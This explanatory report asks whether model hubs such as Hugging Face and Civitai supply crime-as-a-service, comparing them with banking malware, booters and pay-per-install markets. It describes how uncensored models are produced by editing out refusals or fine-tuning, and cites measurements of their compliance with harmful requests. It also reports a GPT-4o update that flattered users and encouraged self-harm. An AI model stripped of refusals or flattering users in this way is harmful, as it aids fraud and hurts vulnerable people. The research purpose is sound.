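# Do Hubs for Sharing Fine-Tuned Open Models Create Crime-as-a-Service?

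## What are model hubs and crime-as-a-service, and what would link them?

A model hub is a website where users upload, find and download artificial intelligence (AI) models and the add-on files that change what those models produce. The best known is Hugging Face, which carries models for text, images, robotics and other uses. Civitai is a hub for people who make images and video. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) calls such sites "model marketplaces" and describes them as a new kind of platform for user-generated content, on which the content is also a working tool. The name suits some of the early firms, such as Algorithmia, founded in 2013, which charged a fee whenever a customer ran a model that somebody else had uploaded. Downloading a model from Hugging Face, however, is usually free.

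Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. Its catalogue page, *Models*, listed 3,192,960 models by late October 2026. About half the models have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads.

### From a developer's release to a user's screen

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights until it does better on a huge collection of examples. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026).

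One member of that family, Qwen3.8-27B, has about 28 billion weights. Alibaba uploads the model's files to Hugging Face, and other people start working on them.

Some users fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on new examples to change what it does. A law firm might use its own contracts, for example, and a game studio its own dialogue. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing than the original training, but if it changes all the weights, the result is another file as large as the original.

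An adapter avoids that. It is a small, separately trained file that changes the output of a large model when a user loads the two together, and it does nothing without the model it was made for. The usual kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are stored in large tables. If one table, W, has d rows and d columns, a LoRA keeps W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d columns), where r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the two thin tables together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. This is why hobbyists can train adapters on home hardware. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the communities that have formed around doing so.

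Users can also merge two or more related models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them, with no new training. They also compress models through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, 28 billion weights take up 56 gigabytes, more than a home graphics card can usually hold. At 4 bits they take up 14 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle, but the model loses some quality.

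The last step is to run the model. Users can do this on their own computer or through hosted inference, where the model runs on someone else's computers and is reached through a website or programming interface. Either way, the user types a request and gets back text or a picture, often without knowing how many people have altered the model since its release.

Developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face. Much of their work is compressing, adapting and sharing other people's models, and their versions are sometimes downloaded more than the originals. In late October 2026, the catalogue showed 117,000 downloads for a new release by the Chinese company DeepSeek and 1.38 million for one compressed version of it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) traced 21% of downloads to fine-tuned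 models and 7% to models that had been modified at least twice.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) shows that the usual form of modification depends on the type of model. Compression is common among language models but almost absent among vision models (under 0.15%), while makers of image generators have adopted adapters. So someone looking for an altered chatbot will probably download a whole model, while someone who wants pictures of a particular face or style will look for an adapter.

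The number of models descended from Qwen is uncertain. Alibaba puts it above 300,000. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 on its own site, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. Different definitions of a descendant may explain some of the gap. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which links 1.86 million models to their parents, reports that along these lines of descent, licences drift from restrictive towards permissive and documentation gets shorter. A developer's conditions of use can therefore disappear within a few generations.

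Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that anyone with a cheap laptop can now remove the refusals from an open-weight model, sometimes within minutes. An uncensored model seldom refuses, because somebody removed the refusals or never trained them in. The hubs list such versions openly, next to the originals.

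Most visible use of the hubs is lawful. More than 30% of Fortune 500 companies keep verified accounts on Hugging Face. Robotics was its largest dataset category in 2025, and scientists use open models for work such as protein folding and drug discovery. Even uncensored models have legitimate users, including security researchers and police forces that simulate possible attacks. Nobody knows exactly what share of use is lawful, because neither the developer nor the hub can see what people do with a model on their own computers.

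### Crimeware and crime-as-a-service

Crimeware is software or infrastructure that people make or sell for committing crimes online. Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of a ready-made part of a crime to people who cannot or do not want to build it themselves.

Booters, websites that sell denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, are a clear example of crime-as-a-service. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it fails. The customer opens an account, pays for a month (often no more than a streaming service costs), enters the address of a school's website or a rival gamer's connection, and chooses how long the attack should last. The operator has already arranged the machines that send the traffic, so the customer doesn't need to know anything about networks. Many of these sites call themselves "stressers", implying that customers only use them to test their own systems.

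Hughes and colleagues trace how crime-as-a-service developed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, small numbers of fairly skilled people built their own tools. Some later began selling tools, but these were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping buyers set them up. Producers then found it more profitable to sell access to the tools and the help together. By 2014 Europol, the European Union's police agency, was warning that crime-as-a-service let less technical criminals in, as ITPro's *Crime-as-a-Service lowers entry barriers to cybercrime world* reported at the time. Europol's latest assessment, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), applies the term to services ranging from cryptocurrency theft to fraudulent phone numbers. Europol also describes closed ransomware groups, which lock or steal victims' data for ransom. Rather than buy these services, they write their own malware and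 host much of their own infrastructure.

Crime-as-a-service already includes dark AI services, which are chatbots or generators that sellers advertise to criminals. They are usually repackaged open or commercial models. These sellers are an obvious place to check whether model hubs supply crime-as-a-service.

### Three tests for a crime market

Many things help criminals without being crime markets. *Plug and Prey* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) provides a stricter standard. It measured the sale of cybercrime goods on eight anonymous online markets and drew its theory from transaction cost economics, which studies the choice between making something and buying it.

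Its central quantity is asset specificity, k, the degree to which a good is tied to a particular seller, location or use. When k = 0, offers are interchangeable ("a booter is a booter"), so buyers can easily switch sellers, and strangers can deal with each other safely enough. As k rises, each side has more to lose if the other lets it down, so both want safeguards, s, such as a contract with special terms. When k is high and s is zero, trade moves from open markets to small invitation-only circles, or the offender may do the work alone.

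Van Wegberg and colleagues define commoditisation as specialised suppliers offering capabilities, services and resources as commodities, which allows outsourcing and lowers the barrier to entry. This definition gives us three tests.

The supplier test is whether specialists trade with one another, as when one person writes malware, another spreads it and a third turns the proceeds into cash. Hubs also have specialists, but the person who compresses a model usually just copies the fine-tuner's file, without payment and often without contact. A family tree of models is therefore evidence of divided labour, but only weak evidence of trade.

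The price test is whether standardised goods sell at competing prices. Booter subscriptions do. A free file fails the test because it has no price to undercut, and an adapter made to order fails because, although it has a price, it is hardly standardised.

The skill test is whether a purchase lets buyers do something they previously lacked the skill to do. In van Wegberg and colleagues' phrase, "knowing what to buy" replaces technical knowledge. Buyers should be compared with themselves without the purchase. Saving a capable programmer an afternoon is a convenience and should not count.

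A free, easy-to-use tool would fail the price test but might pass the skill test more convincingly than anything on sale. If it did, a hub sharing it would make crime easier without creating a market. Even underground markets are unlikely to pass every test fully, since van Wegberg and colleagues found commoditisation there "spottier" than earlier writers had assumed.

### Files, commissions and running services

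These tests should be applied to each part of a hub separately, because a hub can offer three different things: files to copy, paid commissions and running services. Civitai offers all three. Users can download models and adapters, or commission work through a bounty, which on Civitai is a public request for a model, adapter or image with a reward for whoever supplies it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) treats bounties as a paid commissioning system, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* explains that the reward is a virtual currency that users can buy with real money.

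In November 2026 Civitai added a more direct route by letting customers hire a chosen creator to make, for example, a LoRA, according to the changelog in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Civitai holds the payment in escrow and releases it 48 hours after the customer accepts the work. The site also runs models and trains adapters for its users on its own computers.

Anonymous drug and crimeware markets also use escrow, but ordinary freelance sites use it for the same reason. Escrow is a sign that strangers are paying each other for custom work, the high-k case that needs safeguards, but it isn't evidence that the work is illegal.

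An early dispute at Hugging Face involved the difference between hosting a model file and running the model as a service. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board notorious for hateful content and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. Visitors could download it or try it in a "playground" on the company's computers. Gorwa and Veale recount that the chief executive first suggested the file might stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the playground and one-click deployment, which would have kept out people with less technical skill. Staff later blocked the model altogether.

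The distinction also affects what anyone can undo. The operator of a running service can see requests, refuse them, close accounts or shut the service down. A commission involves a buyer, a seller and usually a record of payment. Files that people have already downloaded are much harder to control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because nobody can reliably stop the use of existing copies.

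### Creating, supplying or coexisting

Even if some trade in AI tools passes the three tests, the hub's role in it is still an open question. The hub may have created the market, it may supply inputs to a market that exists elsewhere, or it may exist alongside a market without contributing to it.

If a hub created the market, buyers and sellers should meet and pay there, little comparable trade should have existed before it, and the trade should shrink permanently when the hub bans it. If the hub is a supplier, sales happen on forums, messaging channels or the sellers' own sites, and investigators should be able to trace the product to particular uploads. Removing those uploads should make the product more expensive, worse or harder to find. If the hub and the crime market only coexist, they may share users and even files, but the market would continue much the same without the hub.

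Overlap alone does not show that model hubs create crime-as-a-service, because offenders have always bought lawful things. *Entanglement* (2022), a study of an internet marketing forum, points out that many of the tasks behind cybercrime require technical expertise but not secrecy, so an offender can hire someone to do legal work and then use it illegally. A web designer who unknowingly builds a page for a fraudster has supplied a crime, but we would not say that web design created the market for fraud.

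It is harder to find evidence of what offenders would use if the hub were gone. Sellers or buyers may move to another site, product or method after an intervention, which is called displacement. Here, they could keep the copies they have, find another hub, return to commercial chatbots, or take a developer's original release and modify it themselves so that it no longer refuses requests. Using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, Hughes and colleagues found that offenders who adopted AI had mostly taken up mainstream products. Europol likewise notes that fraudsters often rely on public models whose safeguards they have bypassed with prompts. Both findings suggest that losing the hubs would make little difference to many offenders, at least for text, though forum posts are a poor guide to what closed groups do.

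In early 2026, users of Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, made many sexual images of real people without an adapter or special skill. Grok was therefore a substitute for the hubs, which might otherwise matter more for these images because an adapter can reproduce a particular face.

The best evidence will come from cases where a hub deletes a class of files, ends a paid feature or loses access to a chokepoint, meaning a service that many offenders depend on and few firms supply, such as card payment processing. Researchers can then check whether the trade stops, moves elsewhere or continues.

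## How do underground crimeware markets divide work, set prices and lower skill?

To steal from online bank accounts with malware, criminals have to write the malware, get it onto victims' computers, use it to take over their banking sessions, and turn the balance into money the bank can't take back. Van Wegberg and colleagues call these stages development, distribution, takeover and cash-out, and find much the same stages in ransomware, click fraud and the resale of stolen cards. Researchers have measured sellers and prices at several of these stages, so financial malware is a good comparison for model hubs.

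### One theft, stage by stage

Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, in *Why Them?* (2014), describe Zeus, discovered in 2007, as the most widespread banking malware. The kit let people without deep technical knowledge build and control a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator. Thieves could buy Zeus or a similar kit, SpyEye, instead of developing their own malware. The kits sold for roughly $1,000 to $10,000, according to Thomas, Huang and colleagues in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (2015).

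The kit still had to reach victims. Most popular malware of the period could not spread by itself, so its operators sent infected email attachments, rigged websites, or paid someone who already controlled many computers to install it.

For the takeover, each Zeus operator needed a configuration file that listed the banks to attack. Infected computers downloaded new versions at intervals. The file also contained web injects, code that altered a bank's page in the victim's browser. An inject might add a box for entering a PIN or display a false balance to hide a transfer. Hutchings and Clayton followed four years of forum discussions for *Configuring Zeus* and found people sharing, selling, stealing and trading these files.

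Cash-out was harder to buy ready-made. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so thieves moved money through mules, who receive stolen funds or goods and pass them on. Many mules reportedly answered advertisements for work from home and did not realise what the job was. Thomas and colleagues found preliminary signs that those who steal card data and those who launder the proceeds are different groups, though researchers can see very little of the laundering.

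Specialists also buy from one another. Thomas and colleagues separate profit centres, which bring in money from victims, from support centres, which depend on sales to other criminals for their income. In their example, a spammer who sells replica handbags through Twitter buys fake accounts from a merchant. The merchant needs internet addresses that Twitter has not blocked, workers to solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs) and phone numbers that can receive confirmation codes. An affiliate programme, a business that pays outsiders a commission for bringing in customers, then charges the buyer's card and arranges delivery. Affiliates of this kind typically earn 30–50% of each sale. In the 1990s a spammer would have handled everything from sending the emails to running the warehouse.

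In such a chain, suppliers pass their costs on to everyone who depends on them. Phone verification raised the price of a thousand fraudulent Google accounts from about $30 to $500 because merchants had to buy SIM cards. But Thomas and colleagues do not establish how many criminals buy the services on their price list, and they warn that asking prices can mislead. For example, the main CAPTCHA services charged $1–2 per thousand solutions, while others asked $20.

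### Paying for infections

The best-measured support service is pay-per-install, in which a customer supplies a program and pays to have it installed on other people's computers without their knowledge. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. Their programs imitated the services' own software and repeatedly requested new malware from internet connections in 15 countries, collecting more than a million files.

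The trade has three parties. The client supplies the malware and chooses the countries. The provider runs the service and charges the client. Affiliates infect computers by their own methods, and the provider pays them for each successful installation. An affiliate may be a botnet operator who wants extra income from machines already infected. Clients don't need to know who the affiliates are or how they work.

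Install prices depended on the victim's location. A thousand installs cost $100–180 in the regions most in demand, often the United States and Britain, and $7–8 in the least popular ones, mostly in Asia. The operators of 12 of the world's 20 most prevalent malware families at the time bought installs. Some affiliates seemed to be buying installs from the same service they sold them to, apparently to profit from price differences. Such arbitrage only makes sense when installs are more or less interchangeable.

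Pay-per-install providers could not promise a client sole use of a computer, and each additional infection made the owner more likely to notice and clean the machine. The client also had to disguise its malware from antivirus software by repackaging it every 11 days on average. Third parties sold programs for this, but the client still had to know it was necessary. A similar business served companies whose products were closer to legal. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* found developers of ad injectors and dubious cleanup tools paying $0.10 to $1.50 per install.

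Other criminals sold exploit kits, which are packages of attacks on weaknesses in web browsers and their plug-ins. A kit runs on a web server, checks what software each visitor has and tries an attack that fits. If the attack works, the kit installs the customer's malware. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) analysed 77,000 malicious web addresses and found 32 malware families spreading this way. One kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the addresses.

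Exploit kits were first sold as products and later offered as services. A buyer of the Phoenix kit paid once for a licence. Blackhole's author also rented out servers with the kit already running, and took care of domain names and new attacks. Websites that hosted such attacks survived for a median of only 2.5 hours, so this upkeep was much of what the customer was paying for. Grier and colleagues report rents from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, and say they can't explain why the range is so narrow. Thomas and colleagues report $50 for a day, which seems more plausible, and licences at $700 for three months and $1,500 for a year.

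The evidence on competition is mixed. Nuclear, another kit, also cost $1,500 a year, as one would expect if customers compared offers. Yet the price of a Phoenix licence rose from $400 in November 2009 to at least $2,200 by 2012. Newer attacks may have justified the increase. If so, the kits were competing on quality as branded products, and were less interchangeable than installs.

### Eight anonymous markets

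An offender buys a component when its price, plus the trouble of finding a seller, checking the goods and enforcing the deal, is less than the cost of making it. In van Wegberg and colleagues' theory, that trouble grows with asset specificity (k), the degree to which goods are not interchangeable.

Anonymous markets should therefore attract interchangeable goods, since they offer strangers escrow, reviews and a large audience, but little chance to negotiate. The study used repeated snapshots of eight of these markets, taken from 2011 to 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. Most of the trade was in drugs. The researchers kept about 44,000 listings for digital and miscellaneous goods, with over 564,000 transactions, and sorted them with a text classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. Only buyers could leave feedback, so the researchers counted each piece of feedback as one sale,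 valued at the price at the time.

Cybercrime goods brought in at least $15 million. More than $8 million of that came from business-to-business sales, meaning components for further crimes. Nearly $7 million came from goods for the buyer's own use, such as Netflix accounts and fake identity documents. The table shows van Wegberg and colleagues' measurements of the business-to-business sales.

| Category | Listings | Sellers | Revenue, 2011–2017 | Median price |
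|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | 2,076 | $7,864,318 | $14.85 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | 293 | $286,405 | $8.72 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | 216 | $97,280 | $7.34 |
| Phone services | 261 | 148 | $74,587 | $9.90 |
| Malware, including ransomware | 310 | 162 | $57,598 | $5.45 |
| Botnets | 125 | 79 | $46,904 | $14.73 |
| Exploits | 115 | 75 | $17,603 | $5.26 |
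| Remote access tools | 105 | 65 | $16,070 | $5.41 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | 75 | $12,815 | $5.70 |
| Hosting | 20 | 15 | $1,182 | $16.40 |

Cash-out makes up about 93% of the total. The category's name is a little misleading, because its best-selling items were card numbers, full sets of stolen card details, and guides to making money or recruiting mules. A buyer of card details still has to turn them into cash, and the authors note that selling a guide is not the same as doing the job for somebody.

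The five categories of hacking tools in the narrow sense (malware, botnets, exploits, remote access tools and phone apps) earned about $151,000 in total over six years. In the same markets, just under 10% of sellers took 80% of business-to-business revenue. The researchers found no web injects, an essential part of a bank theft, even when they searched for them by keyword. They also found no customer support for victims, which ransomware groups need to collect payments.

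These results explain the word "spottier", since nearly every stage had something on sale, but often only a niche product. The markets also grew slowly, with monthly revenue outside cash-out going from about $5,000 in 2013 to $15,000 in 2017. The FBI put ransomware's takings for 2016 at over $1 billion. If a newcomer could assemble a ransomware business from parts, profits on that scale should have drawn many buyers and made the markets grow quickly. Van Wegberg and colleagues conclude that some critical parts were still hard to buy.

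The figures are lower bounds, since some buyers leave no feedback and the snapshots missed some sales. For AlphaBay as a whole, drugs included, the same method gives $223 million, while an American court filing gives $450 million, which the study describes as somewhat too high. Even if revenue from hacking tools were doubled, it would still be tiny. A more serious limitation is that anonymous markets suit one-off purchases but work poorly for subscriptions, affiliate programmes and sellers who don't use English. Pay-per-install and rented exploit kits are among the businesses they suit poorly. The study is therefore good evidence that the open sale of components was small, but weaker evidence about crime-as-a-service in general.

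Custom listings fit the theory less neatly. Sellers created 6,310 of them, each intended for a single buyer, and they earned $5.8 million. Many had nothing to do with hacking, but some offered, for example, a modified keylogger or hacked computers in a particular country. Apparently escrow and reviews gave people enough confidence to order specific goods from strangers in an open market. Sellers can make good money from custom orders without producing a commodity, which matters for any hub that lets users commission work.

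### Eleven years on an open forum

Forums might have hosted the trade that anonymous markets lacked. In *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum*, Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán (2021) classified the opening posts of about 1.1 million discussions in the market section of Hack Forums, one of the largest and oldest English-language hacking forums. The data covered November 2007 to December 2018.

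A post counted as a service if its author rented out infrastructure, offered to commit a crime for the customer, or sold a product with ongoing remote services or lifetime support. Help with installation alone did not count. By this definition, about 16% of opening posts involved a service, and 3% involved products such as malware. Another 40% were about accounts for games, email and social media, and 13% were about cash-out, including plain currency exchange.

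The researchers found nine of the 28 kinds of service described in earlier literature. Botnets, fake popularity on social media, and traffic (which includes denial-of-service attacks) made up more than 60% of both supply and demand. Fourteen of the 28 never appeared among the 662 posts that the researchers labelled by hand, and the researchers dropped another five that had too few examples. These 19 services were probably rare, but some may have been present in the remaining million posts, because a classifier can't find a category it wasn't trained to recognize.

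Trading posts peaked in 2011–2012 and then declined, while services kept roughly the same share throughout. This contradicts the common view that services were taking over cybercrime, at least on a forum that beginners could easily find. Closed forums may have developed differently, but services that only insiders can reach do little for beginners.

In every category, at least half of the sellers asked customers to continue by private message or in a chat app, where researchers could not see the final price or whether anybody paid. Public advertisements are therefore good evidence of what people offer but not of what they earn. The same problem arises with criminal AI services.

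### When the code was free

Most files on a model hub are free, so the closest precedent is crimeware that became free. Zeus became free in 2011, when its code leaked, and Mirai in 2016, when its author published the code.

Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) reported the leak on 10 May and predicted that malware writers would improve the code, making the threat "potentially bigger and more widespread". Variants followed, including Ice IX, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trend Micro engineer spots Zeus getting a major facelift* traced to the leaked code. Ice IX's promoters advertised protection from the trackers that researchers used to monitor Zeus, but the protection did not work. Another variant, Citadel, also stole banking data.

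Free code did not end the trade in paid versions. Hutchings and Clayton found forum members offering Zeus as a subscription, and Dell SecureWorks, a security company, classed several of the main banking botnets of 2013 as private, including Shylock, Bugat and Gozi. Evidently, some criminals wanted better code than the public version and either paid for it or kept it to themselves.

It is harder to say whether the leak increased theft. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues studied about 11,000 Zeus configuration files from 2009 to early 2013, which targeted 2,412 internet domains. Attackers tried new targets all the time and dropped half of them within four weeks. But the number of domains under attack at any one time had a ceiling, which did not change after the leak. The web injects were well over 90% similar from one attack to the next, and only 1% of the code appeared just once. Criminals were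 copying, selling or stealing injects instead of writing them. The most technical parts had therefore become easy to get, yet the range of targets did not grow. The researchers suggest that something else limited the attacks, perhaps the recruitment of mules.

This evidence is indirect. The number of targets could stay constant while the number of victims at each bank rose, and CRN's *Zeus Malware Attacks Increase, Steals Account Credentials* reported a surge in infections among customers of the security company Trend Micro from February to mid-May, after Citadel had appeared. None of these studies measured how much money thieves took before and after the leak. Still, a bottleneck in cash-out would be consistent with van Wegberg and colleagues' finding that critical parts remained hard to buy.

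The most successful Zeus group moved away from outsourcing, as the theory predicts for highly specific assets. Peterson's *GameOver Zeus* describes a ring that began with the ordinary kit and underground suppliers. Over the years it grew into an integrated fraud operation with its own private version of the kit, and caused an estimated $100 million of losses.

Mirai infected routers, cameras and video recorders whose owners had never changed the factory password, and used them for denial-of-service attacks. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracked it from August 2016 to February 2017 using 4.7 million monitored internet addresses, decoy devices, and a program that posed as an infected machine to collect the operators' commands.

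Mirai's author published its code on Hack Forums on 30 September 2016. Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016) explains that he hoped other people's botnets would help hide his own. Competing versions soon appeared. By mid-October the original network was giving way to two others, and on 21 October one of these attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers, with no infrastructure shared between groups, as well as 48 different password lists and 15,194 attacks.

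Not all of this growth came from publication. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that several variants existed before the release, and the count of attacks began only three days before it, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. The number of separate control groups is only a rough guide to the number of operators.

Infections did not multiply along with the variants. Softpedia reported in October that the botnet had more than doubled, but Antonakakis and colleagues, who avoided counting IP addresses because devices change them often, describe a population of 200,000–300,000 devices until late November. It then jumped to 600,000 when one group added an attack on a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers suffered an outage, soon patched their routers, and by the end of February 2017 the total had fallen to about 100,000, although the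 code was still freely available. The operators were competing for a limited supply of badly protected devices, and each copy of Mirai killed rival malware on the machines it took over. Reaching the brief peak required someone who could add a new attack to the published code.

The code clearly remained useful to other criminals over a longer period. Joven (2018), in *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath*, counted 13,281 samples of malware for such devices in 2016, 33,918 in 2017 and 80,853 in 2018. Mirai made up about 3%, 49% and 31% of these, or roughly 400, 16,600 and 25,000 samples. Each sample is a distinct file and does not necessarily represent a new attacker or victim. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) classifies variants by features such as their settings, attack methods and password lists, which anyone with the source code can edit.

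Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* examined the source code of seven variants that appeared in July 2018 and found that they differed little from the original. It describes inexperienced hackers who make minor changes, assemble a botnet and in some cases rent it out. The free code let people run an attack they would have struggled to write, and some of them then became suppliers. Publication alone doesn't guarantee this. Joven lists four earlier leaks of code for similar botnets, going back to 2008, but Mirai was the first of its kind to become a high-profile threat.

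The difference between Zeus and Mirai probably comes from what each crime needs besides code. A bank thief needs money mules, which leaked software doesn't provide. A denial-of-service attack is complete once the traffic arrives, so it needs little more than software and vulnerable devices. If this is right, a free model should matter most for crimes that are complete once the model produces its output, such as a sexual image meant to humiliate someone, and less for frauds that still have to extract and launder money. Hubs differ from these leaks, however, because they offer search, instructions and a steady flow of new versions rather than a single release of raw code.

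### What it takes to pass

Pay-per-install passes the supplier test. Clients, providers and affiliates do separate jobs, money changes hands at each step, and an affiliate unhappy with one provider can sell to another. Showing that a supplier relationship exists requires evidence of payment or repeated dealings. Shared code is weak evidence here too, because some people using Zeus configuration files had stolen them.

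A market passes the price test if it has a going rate for a standard unit, such as a thousand American installs or a thousand solved CAPTCHAs, and that rate changes with supply and demand. Exploit kits come close, although brand and quality had more influence on their prices. Zeus subscriptions continued after the code leaked and became free. Customers may have been paying for hosting, updates and support, so a paid service should be compared with other services of the same kind. The existence of a free download alone doesn't show that the service's price is a swindle.

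The skill test has the least evidence, even for established crimeware. Van Wegberg (2020), in *Outsourcing Cybercrime*, argues that many offenders outsource because they lack the skills for parts of their business. This is plausible, but it explains their motive and doesn't show that they then complete the crime. Booters most clearly pass the test. Pay-per-install passes for only one stage, because it spares the client from breaking into computers, but the client still needs working malware, a disguise for it and a way to collect the money.

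When a purchase replaced nearly all the skill, the buyers were often not trying to build a criminal business. Van Wegberg and colleagues note that booters seem mostly to attract individuals who attack other individuals, and that a police operation against a remote access tool suggested the same pattern. Such buyers don't need to turn their attacks into cash, so a single easy tool can be enough.

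## Who makes modified language models, and who builds services on them?

The supplier test is whether specialists trade with one another. People who modify language models on Hugging Face specialise, and other people run paid services on the modified models. This resembles the supply chain behind banking malware, except that most of the goods are free and much of the final use is legal.

### Finding uncensored models by their ancestry

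In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to find the uncensored language models on Hugging Face. They could not test every model, since the hub already had about 700,000 in June 2024 and each took at least ten minutes to install. Uploaders' descriptions were often incomplete, but many name the models and datasets that a model came from, which can suggest that it is uncensored. For example, one page did not mention safeguards but listed training data known to contain harmful content.

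By July 2025 the researchers had collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual or otherwise explicit). They put these models and 1,309 datasets into a graph and linked any two if somebody had used one to make the other. Each model or dataset v starts with a list of numbers, h(v), that summarises its description and its stated parents. A neural network then computes a new list:

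h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

The sum covers v's neighbours u. W is a table of numbers the network learns in training, and α(v,u) is the weight given to neighbour u. The weights for v add up to 1. The network uses h′(v) to estimate how likely v is to be uncensored. A model with uncensored parents will therefore often be labelled uncensored too, even if its own page is nearly blank.

The researchers trained the network on 1,218 models labelled uncensored, the same number labelled censored, and 171 labelled datasets. It correctly classified about 99% of the labelled models held back from training, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. It then classified 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored.

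The 99% figure slightly overstates how well the network performs. The labels came from descriptions and tags rather than tests, and the censored examples were official releases by companies and other organisations. Telling those from hobbyists' files tagged "uncensored" is easier than judging an ordinary hobbyist's fine-tune. One of the network's known mistakes was Llama-3.2-1B, an official Meta model with safety training, whose page carried a warning about unpredictable output.

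So the researchers also ran some of the models. They picked 12 at random from each of four production methods and added their uncensored parent models, for a total of 84. They put 55 harmful requests to each model and report that all 84 were uncensored. But on average these models answered 69% of the requests, even though the researchers counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. The 22 censored models in the comparison answered 23%, so "uncensored" is evidently a matter of degree. The uncensored models answered 89% of the requests about malware and 79% of those about fraud, but only 40% of those for adult content, even though sexual role-play is one of the most common uses their makers advertise.

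### Most of the work is copying

Two security professionals then read the models' pages to find out how people had made them, and could tell for 11,368 of the 11,598 models. The table combines Lin and colleagues' counts with their test results for 12 models from each group. A few models appear in more than one group.

| Method | Models | Harmful requests answered by the parent models | By the new models |
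|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Editing out refusals | 548 | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 744 | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Fine-tuners add something new to a model, such as a style of role-play or more knowledge of hacking. Most who describe their technique used LoRA or a similar method that takes little computing power. They also depend on people who assemble training data, and 87 of the models were trained on one popular dataset, Capybara. Editing out refusals, by contrast, teaches a model nothing new. People who merge models combine an uncensored model with another that is better at, say, reasoning. People who compress models make the result small enough to run on a home computer.

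Only the first two groups made much difference to what a model would answer. They produced 2,168 models, about 19% of the total. The rest answer the same requests as their parent models.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published an uncensored original since January 2024 and at least 1,011 that had published compressed copies. Only 24% of the makers also redistributed models. Making them is mostly an occasional hobby, since 61% of makers published just one. Copying is much more concentrated, since three accounts published 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies.

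The largest of the three, mradermacher, accounts for 36%. It takes public requests, in about 3,000 discussions so far, and partly automates its conversions. Another of the three belongs to a student in Cyprus who is affiliated with the same team and has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Only 364 of these were uncensored copies, so removing safeguards is not the account's main purpose.

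10a Labs saw no coordination between makers and copiers. The copiers take files that are already public. Unlike an affiliate in pay-per-install, the maker normally gets nothing from the copier and may not know about the copy. The public requests are closer to a business relationship, but the service requested is free.

### How much the changes matter, and for how many users

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories, the folders where uploaders keep a model's files, under 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may have lost few or none of their safeguards.

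The study ran 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. An AI judge scored the answers, and in 99.7% of 300 cases its verdict on whether the model had complied matched the author's. The selection of modified models favoured large and recent ones from each family, so the 20 were not a random sample. Still, Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with different requests and a different scoring method.

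Some of the unsafe requests tested whether models followed Chinese censorship rather than whether they would help with crime, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. But compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Partial answers counted as compliance, and the study did not check whether the scripts would fool anyone.

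One unmodified model from DeepSeek complied with 39% of the requests, about twice the average for its group. The original developer's choices therefore also affect compliance, and a person who wants a compliant model doesn't always need a modified one.

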